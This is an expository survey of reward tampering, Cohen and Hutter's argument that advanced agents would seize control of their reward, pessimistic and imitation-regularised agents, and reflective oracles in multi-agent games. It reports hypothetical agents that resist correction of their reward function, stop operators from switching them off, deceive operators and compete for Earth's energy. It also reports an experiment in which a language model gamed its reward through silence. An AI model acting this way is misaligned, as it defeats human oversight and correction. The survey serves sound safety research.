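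Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, considers the single Bayesian reasoner clearly the best option, and its only disadvantage to be the amount of computation it needs. He is more worried that the guarantees depend on how one models the situation. For example, a person may think better after a good night's sleep. One could model this as a change to the person's policy or as a fixed policy that takes tiredness as an input, and the theory treats the two differently.

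### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt and Hutter later marked their report as superseded by a paper that first appeared in 2019. The revised version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. It also states more precisely which assumptions each remedy requires.

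The method uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an incentive to change something only if its actions can affect it and the change can increase the reward the agent maximises. For example, the agent has no incentive to alter the future reward function unless a chain of arrows leads from an action through that function to the reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain.

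The paper compares several designs in a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function when the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
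| Scores plans with its present function and foresees that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores plans with its present function and ignores that effect | Lets the user correct the function and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended function directly from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

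The second and third agents both use simulation optimisation, which the paper renames current-RF (reward function) optimisation. Only the second evaluates its future realistically, so it protects the mistaken reward function.

The guarantees assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. An agent that learns directly from the user also has an incentive to obtain more information, and the theorem does not rule out interrogating the user by force.

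Everitt and colleagues identify a disadvantage of direct learning besides the computational cost that Shah mentions. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's data relates to it. Designers have to specify this relationship in advance, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

The paper uses a second grid world to study tampering with the reward function's input. In it, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own camera image. One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, as in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations contain enough information about the task.

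Another solution is to base the reward on the full history, which includes the actions that added the fake diamonds. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, there is always a reward function that rewards the agent only for following it. But a designer who knew such a policy could program it directly, without a reward function.

Even if these remedies work, designers still need a reward function that represents what they want, or a reliable way to learn one. The CoastRunners agent tampered with neither its reward function nor its observations, so a design that only prevents tampering would not have stopped it from circling. Other proposals make the agent pessimistic about its rewards or have it imitate a human.

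## Agents that seize the reward and agents that hold back

AIXI would have a reason to tamper with its reward signal even if the signal perfectly measured what its designers want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal represents. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

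### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in an article for The Decoder with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

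Ring and Orseau's delusion box assumed that the agent already considered tampering possible. This argument explains how the agent would get the idea.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the prior and the horizon. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.8, and the test takes one step of neglected work. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave a sheet with a 1 in place and gain 0.2 per step. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses 0.8 once. Let the program for the camera hypothesis be $k$ bits longer than the one for the box hypothesis. With $n$ steps left, the agent runs the test when

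$$n > 4 \times 2^k$$

For a difference of 10 bits, this is about 4,100 steps. For 40 bits, it is more than four trillion.

### Six assumptions

Cohen goes through the assumptions behind the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Each of them can fail:

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | A narrow system that does one fixed task well without such reasoning |
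| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to avoid untested actions |
| The box hypothesis doesn't start out far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | A chess program |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that counts only the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would secure the reward permanently, and the agent can find it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
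| The agent beats less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than the people who oppose it |

The first four rows imply that the agent runs the test and then tries to control the camera's input. AIXI satisfies the top two by definition, because it considers every program and plans with all of them. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on the relative plausibility of the two hypotheses, which varies between settings. A program that describes only the rules of chess is far shorter than one that describes a planet with a computer running a chess game. But if an agent already needs a detailed model of people, computers and cameras for its work, the camera hypothesis takes only a few more bits.

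The last two rows make tampering dangerous to people. If the agent held up a sheet of paper, its operators would remove the paper and switch the agent off, so to secure lasting reward the agent would have to stop them from interfering. Cohen adds that the agent could always make its reward more secure, for example by building a comet defence that raised the probability of permanent reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Since such measures take energy, he and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

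The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photo of a smiling person over the lens and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photo.

### Would a trained system plan for reward?

One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. The operators could signal this with a button. But all the data would still fit a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thought such measures might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to take seriously, and that this was a question for further research.

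Other advanced agents could act as guards, but Cohen doubts they would be reliable. If they also wanted to control their own rewards, the agent they were guarding could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them.

Alex Turner raised a more fundamental objection in a forum post, arguing that a trained system does not optimise reward. Training uses reward to adjust or select a policy, much as a breeder selects the best dog of a litter. The trained system need not have any concept of reward, just as the dog need not know it was selected.

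Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes along. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of its goal, and it could tamper with that observation. He also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any human without trying to. In his terms, training has made a program that aims only to win at chess certain that reward comes from winning, so the program violates the assumption that the camera hypothesis is plausible.

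Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it selected humans for having descendants, yet few people plan their lives around this. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on the results of real lives, so people have not had time to adapt to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world, however, could test policies in situations that had not yet occurred.

These replies make it plausible that a very capable agent with changing tasks would treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, but they don't show that current training methods will produce such an agent. Turner's objection is to generalising from AIXI to systems that people train. It doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because AIXI's formula explicitly maximises reward.

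Because the argument is conditional, designers can look for an agent that violates one of its assumptions. In one proposal, Cohen seals the agent in a room with its operator and designs it to maximize only the rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. The agent might still deceive the operator, but it would gain nothing from plans that produced rewards only later. The proposal depends on secure engineering, and everything useful has to reach the outside world through the operator.

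### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that has little reason to run the test with the sheet of paper. It starts with a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does, but doesn't average over all environments. It ranks them by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It then values each policy by the worst environment in this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, and picks the policy with the highest such value:

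$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_t)$$

Suppose the agent has three models of the world and can choose between a familiar plan and an untested one. One of the models, Model C, predicts that the untested plan ends all reward.

| Model | Weight | Value of familiar plan | Value of untested plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

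An agent that averages over the models, like AIXI, expects 0.47 from the familiar plan and 0.75 from the untested one, so it takes the untested plan. With $\beta = 0.8$, the pessimistic agent keeps models A and B. The worst values are 0.4 for the familiar plan and 0.7 for the untested one, so it also takes the untested plan. With $\beta = 0.95$, it has to keep C as well, which lowers the worst value of the untested plan to 0, so the agent stays with the familiar plan.

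By itself, such an agent would never learn that C is wrong. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a human or a policy that designers already trust, who can choose actions for the agent. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor, as in Thompson sampling. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value in the sampled models exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0.

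Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would carry out the untested plan, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent's pessimistic value is 0.4. If it draws A, the mentor's advantage is 0.5, and the agent defers with probability 0.25. If it draws B, the advantage is 0.3 and the probability is 0.15. If it draws C, it doesn't defer. Overall, it defers with probability about 0.2. If the mentor then tries the plan and receives any reward above 0, this refutes C. The agent keeps only A and B, and from then on it prefers the new plan even with $\beta = 0.95$.

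### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Let $\pi^\beta$ be the pessimistic policy, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\mu$ the true environment. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \left(V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_t)\right) \ge 0$$

Any shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks to zero over time, as does the probability that the agent asks for help. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Neither result gives a bound on how long the agent needs.

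The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the action "heads" gives a reward of 1, the action "tails" gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

Their other main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event $E$, it bounds the probability that the agent's own action ever causes $E$ for the first time:

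$$P(\text{the agent sets the precedent for } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. It keeps the agent from causing a catastrophe in the same way that the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from exploring. The constant $c_E$ is the starting weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. This ratio stays the same until $E$ happens, because until then the two environments assign the same probabilities to percepts.

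If the weight of $\mu_E$ is greater than $1-\beta$, the agent has to keep $\mu_E$ in its set. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a plan with a higher value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. Bad luck can lower the weight of the true environment, and the weight of $\mu_E$ with it, but the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent.

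Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. For example, the agent may never cover its camera because one of the models it keeps predicts that doing so would end all reward. The theorem requires only that a program can recognise $E$ within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of models.

However, $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If $\mu_E$ needs 10 more bits than $\mu$, and $\mu$ starts with weight 1/2, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires $1-\beta$ below about 5 in a million. If $\mu$ starts with weight $2^{-100}$, the limit drops to about $8 \times 10^{-36}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

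The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so the agent avoids causing a first cure for a disease just as it avoids causing a first disaster. The theorem also does not protect against an event that has already happened once, or one that the mentor causes.

The agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models. Cohen said in the interview that he was trying to build a practical pessimistic learner and that something wasn't working. Gaskett (2003), whom Cohen and Hutter cite, found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less extreme, because $\beta$ lets it ignore the least probable models.

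### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a different kind of caution. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to collect reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the imitator $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

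A policy that always takes an action the imitator gives probability 1/10,000 incurs a penalty of $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the imitator gives the action probability 0, the penalty is infinite. If the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person, the agent could therefore never do anything that the person would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this protection fails when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, which averages over the person's actions and gives a divergence of only 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person, averaged over the agent's own actions, is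 infinite.

Their main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this. Suppose a simple event $E$ happens for the first time, after the history $h_t$. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy exceeds $v$ at a cost, in bits, of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h_t))$$

Here $K(U)$ is the complexity of the agent's utility function, and $d$ is a small constant. The last term is the complexity of a number that the search for a good policy needs as input.

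The proof again uses hypotheses that change their predictions after $E$. For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that is identical until $E$ and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's utility. If the change adds 20 bits of code, the altered hypotheses have at least about a millionth of the total weight. The data can't reduce this share, because all the data come from before $E$. After $E$, the agent can follow the altered hypotheses with a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues.

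A policy that maximises a simple utility function, such as the sum of rewards, has a short description, even if it involves seizing control of the reward. The imitator tends not to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation, and a reward-seeking agent looks for behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out.

More training data barely helps, because the bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data and simple first-time events become rarer only gradually. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to how self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

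### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The 2024 paper also tests part of the argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further training by reward, played the student and also served as the imitator. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process), and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

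Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because its agent had learned too little. The other agents learned to give empty replies. An empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The agents used much of their budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

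A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 10-nat agent | Original model, 84.7% | Original model, 71.0% |
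| Original model and 20-nat agent | Original model, 88.7% | Original model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence less common, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. A low average divergence per token is therefore a poor safeguard, because a single divergence can change the agent's behavior lastingly.

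The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour while diverging little from it, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and nothing in the setup corresponded to a first-time event. The experiment also used a fixed divergence budget instead of the usual constant penalty per token, which Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning.

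### An imitator that asks for help

The 2024 paper's proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had developed earlier. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, it might have three models of how a teacher responds to a question:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
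|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Asks a question back | 0.099 | 0.1999 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Says nothing | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities sum to 0.85, so they form a semimeasure. The missing 0.15 is the probability that it asks the person for help. An agent with a finite KL budget can't choose silence, because one plausible model gives silence zero probability.

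If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Staying close to the imitator is then at least as strict as staying close to the person. By keeping more models, designers can make it as likely as they want that the true model always stays in the set. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

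Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction could keep an agent from using superhuman abilities. They also don't know how to approximate the pessimistic imitator on a real computer. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because the same possibility might be missing from every model.

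## Two AIXI agents facing each other

AIXI's class contains every environment that a program can generate, but it can still lack one that matters, such as an environment that includes a second AIXI. Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies, a game in which each player shows one side of a coin. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and agent 2 gets it if they differ. The loser gets 0, and the game repeats forever. Each agent's environment consists of the rules of the game and the other agent's policy.

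### Why neither agent can represent the other

AIXI's class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. If agent 2 always breaks ties in the same way, the history determines its next move. A program that approximated the probabilities of agent 2's moves from below would eventually put one move above one half, and that is the move agent 2 makes. Agent 2 therefore belongs to agent 1's class only if some program can compute agent 2's moves.

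No program can compute agent 2's moves, because Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable also applies to matching pennies. The environment that defeats the program is then an opponent that beats agent 2 as long as agent 2 makes the moves the program computes, and lets it win forever once it makes a different move.

The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to either agent. In any case, they couldn't both learn to predict each other's exact moves, because agent 1 would then always match and agent 2 would always avoid matching.

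Adding agent 2's policy to agent 1's class may not fix this, because agent 1 chooses its actions by averaging over its class, so the addition can change its policy. Agent 2's class may then lack agent 1's new policy, even if it contained the old one. Adding the new policy to agent 2's class can change agent 2's policy in turn, and agent 1's class may lack the result. To avoid this regress, the agents need a class of policies that contains the best responses they compute by averaging over that same class. Finding a large class of this kind is known as the grain of truth problem.

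### Learning to play an equilibrium

The problem comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own rewards, hold private beliefs about each other's strategies, and choose best responses to those beliefs. They prove that if every player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, all of them eventually predict the future of the game accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

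In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. A single round of matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show each side with probability 1/2. If agent 2 showed heads 60 percent of the time, agent 1 would do best by always showing heads, and agent 2 would then do better by always showing tails.

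The learning part of the theorem depends on the same dominance property as Solomonoff's predictor. Once all players predict accurately, a best response to their beliefs is almost a best response to what the others actually do.

This gives a reason to expect equilibrium play, which is otherwise hard to justify. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to adopt an equilibrium strategy when strategies are private. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock would naturally choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to pick all three equally often.

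Small classes with a grain of truth are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in the current round, but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect. For each $t$, possibly infinite, let policy $t$ cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player that is sure its opponent uses one of these policies cooperates until it thinks the opponent is likely to defect soon, and then defects first. This behaviour is itself one of the policies in the class, whatever the player's prior.

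However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit for tat to such a class destroys the property. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, returning to cooperation after a defection can bring more reward, but no policy in the original class does this.

### The conflict between prediction and optimisation

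Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that the difficulty extends to many repeated games. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. He calls the required diversity neutrality. Roughly, a class of strategies is neutral if it is symmetric across the players and their actions, contains the trivial variants of each of its strategies, and contains, for every random strategy, a deterministic one that uses only moves the random one might make.

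In a 1996 version of the paper, Nachbar explains the argument with matching pennies. For any deterministic policy $s$ of agent 1, agent 2 has a policy $s'$ that computes the next move of $s$ and shows the other side, so agent 1 loses every round. If agent 1 could learn to predict $s'$, it would eventually foresee these losses and stop following $s$. So if $s$ is a best response to agent 1's beliefs, those beliefs must prevent it from learning to predict $s'$. But $s'$ is a trivial variant of $s$, so agent 2's class contains it if the classes are neutral. Agent 1 therefore cannot learn to predict a policy that its opponent might well use.

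Random policies don't avoid the conflict. If a random policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy that makes only moves the random one might make, and a neutral class contains at least one such policy.

Nachbar's standard examples of neutral classes are sets of strategies below some complexity limit. A player who can learn to predict every strategy in such a set has a best response that exceeds the limit. AIXI fits this pattern because its class includes every computable policy, while its own policy is incomputable. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result to a large class of repeated games and a different diversity condition. These theorems show that open-minded beliefs alone don't guarantee successful learning, but they don't imply that learning always fails.

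### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way for players to reason about opponents as powerful as themselves. Two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt doesn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that use the same oracle.

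A reflective oracle, the device on which Kim and Lee's AIQI relies, answers questions about programs that may themselves use it. These programs can also flip coins. A query consists of a program $T$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$. If $T$ always halts with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
P(T = 1) > p \quad &\Rightarrow \quad O(T, p) = 1 \\
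P(T = 1) < p \quad &\Rightarrow \quad O(T, p) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities.

This freedom prevents a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about itself. Suppose $T$ contains its own code, queries the oracle about $T$ with $p = 1/2$, and outputs the opposite of the answer. The table shows what happens for different oracles.

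| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that $T$ outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only an oracle that answers 1 with probability 1/2 is consistent. If the program used $p = 0.3$ instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. In matching pennies, let $u_1$ be agent 1's expected reward for each side. Agent 1 constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

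$$\frac{u_1(\text{heads}) - u_1(\text{tails}) + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. It shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if the answer is 0. If agent 2 shows heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $q$ to agent 1 and tails is worth $1-q$, so the formula gives exactly $q$. Agent 1 therefore shows heads if $q$ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below.

Agent 2 does the same with its own rewards. If agent 1 shows heads with probability $r$, agent 2's program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$, so agent 2 shows heads if $r$ is below 1/2. The only consistent solution is $q = r = 1/2$, where both agents are indifferent and the oracle's random answers determine their moves. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. The agents treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, whereas classical game theory requires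 a separate list of players.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

The program that contradicts the oracle has a consistent solution, but the oracle has to answer every query about every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They start with two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other the probability that each program outputs 1. At first, these probabilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1.

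Rules then determine which new tables are acceptable corrections of the old ones. The corrected answer to a query with threshold $p$ is 1 if the old tables give the program an output probability above $p$, and 0 if they give one below $p$. If the output probability equals $p$, any probability of answering 1 is acceptable. The corrected entry for a program follows from its next computing step. For example, if the program flips a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two states it may reach. If it calls the oracle, the average is weighted by the old probabilities of the oracle's answers.

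A pair of tables that is an acceptable correction of itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that the average of two acceptable corrections is also acceptable and that corrections remain acceptable in the limit.

The oracle can satisfy these conditions because it can randomise. For the program that does the opposite, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0 as the oracle's probability of answering 1 passes 1/2. No oracle restricted to a fixed answer of 0 or 1 could meet this requirement. At the threshold, the conditions allow any probability, so the oracle can satisfy them by answering 1 with probability 1/2.

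Fallenstein and colleagues also show a connection in the opposite direction. For certain finite sets of queries, they construct a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers for the oracle.

### A class that contains its own best agents

In the examples so far, the agents knew each other's code. AIXI has to learn about its opponent from experience, so it needs a mixture over possible environments. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor described a reflective version of AIXI in 2015 but did not prove that a program with the oracle could carry out its optimal policy. Leike and colleagues proved this and used the result to solve the grain of truth problem.

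The reflective-oracle version of AIXI uses a larger class of environments than AIXI does. The class contains every environment that a program can generate by flipping coins and querying a fixed reflective oracle $O$. It is still countable, and it includes every computable environment.

Some of these programs may never produce an output, and the oracle can also assign the missing probability to outputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.7. Between these values, it may give either answer. A binary search over $p$ might find that the answers switch at 0.6. The completed environment then outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The agent can use the oracle to find these probabilities to any desired accuracy.

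The proof that the class contains its own best agents has three steps:

1. A program with the oracle can approximate the mixture of all environments in the class from below, and the oracle completes this mixture to an ordinary probability distribution. The completed mixture belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.
2. For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can calculate the value of each action to any accuracy. It plans far enough ahead that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.
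3. The agent compares two actions through a query with threshold 1/2, as in matching pennies. If one action is better, the oracle has to identify it. If they are equally good, either answer is optimal.

The last step lets the agent settle a tie between two equal values with one random answer. On an ordinary computer, AIXI can get stuck on such a tie because its estimates of the two values can keep changing order forever.

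The optimal policy needs only a program and the oracle, so any environment that combines a computable game with such agents also belongs to the class. An agent can therefore consider another agent of its own kind without enlarging its class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, but Leike notes in his thesis that here the environment may contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

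### How far the oracle is from computable

Leike and colleagues show that a suitable oracle is limit-computable, although the fixed-point proof doesn't provide a method for finding its answers. Their procedure lists all queries and searches for consistent answers.

At stage $k$, the search assigns provisional answer probabilities to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in these queries for at most $k$ steps each, and rejects the probabilities if the outputs already contradict them. Otherwise it adds another query and uses finer rounding. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and changes an earlier probability.

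Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through this search never leads to a contradiction. The search has finitely many options at each stage, so it returns to any given stage only finitely many times, and every answer therefore converges.

With this oracle, the action probabilities of an exactly optimal agent are limit-computable too, whereas the limit-computable version of AIXI must fall slightly short of the optimal value. The oracle can't solve the halting problem, because it can answer at random, and random answers don't contain the necessary information.

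### Games whose rules the agents don't know

A grain of truth is enough for accurate prediction, but not for good play when the agents have to discover the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents with the enlarged class play matching pennies without knowing that they are playing it. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always shows heads, so agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins the rest.

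Each agent could win every round if it responded to the other's pattern. But under suitable dogmatic priors, each expects a reward of 0 forever if it departs from its own pattern. Neither agent's expected reward falls low enough to justify the risk, so both keep to their patterns forever. Both act optimally given their beliefs and predict their percepts correctly, yet they never approach an equilibrium.

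Thompson sampling solves this problem because it makes the agents explore. In every environment of the class, the expected gap between a Thompson sampler's value and the best achievable value goes to zero. A program with access to the oracle can also run the sampler's policy if the prior weights sum to 1 and are computable to any accuracy. A game with several Thompson samplers is therefore an environment in the class for each of them, so each one eventually plays almost as well as possible against the others.

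For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response converges to 1. For example, once an agent's expected gap from a best response is 0.001, the probability that its actual gap is 0.05 or more is at most 2 percent. The result covers any computable game, competitive or cooperative, including games without repeated rounds. The agents need not know at first that other agents exist.

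The agents reach an equilibrium, but they learn to respond well only in situations that actually arise, so they may respond badly to a move that has not come up in play. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when the rules are unknown. Agents that know the rules and each other's policies can play optimally after every possible history.

As with a single agent, the guarantee doesn't protect against traps. Thompson samplers count as in equilibrium even if their exploration has left them unable to get any more reward.

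### Convergence in known games

Leike and colleagues also claimed that Bayes-optimal agents converge to equilibrium in a known repeated game, and that this follows directly from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that this claim lacked a proof and an explicit class of policies, and they supplied both in a 2025 paper.

The class contains every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out. A mixture policy, called $\zeta$ (zeta), represents an agent's ignorance about its opponent. It must belong to this class and dominate all of its members. The usual simplicity weights make this difficult because they sum to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. The probability of the next action is a ratio of two sums that use these weights, so a program may not be able to approximate it from below.

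Their program for $\zeta$ avoids the problem by referring to itself. It obtains its own code and uses the oracle to calculate, to any accuracy, the probability that its completed version gave to the past actions. It then divides by this probability, which leaves a quantity that it can approximate from below. The oracle completes the result to a full probability distribution.

Each agent believes that every opponent follows $\zeta$, and plays a best response to that belief. Because the best response belongs to the class, $\zeta$ always assigns its behavior at least a fixed positive fraction of the true probability. This meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so the agents converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable repeated game in which they know their own rewards and see each other's actions. In matching pennies, agents that heavily discount future rewards end up showing heads and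 tails each with probability close to 1/2.

This outcome is surprising because a deterministic policy can always achieve the highest expected value, so a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise. But a program with the oracle typically can't carry out the deterministic optimal policies, so the agents use the oracle's random answers when two actions are equally good.

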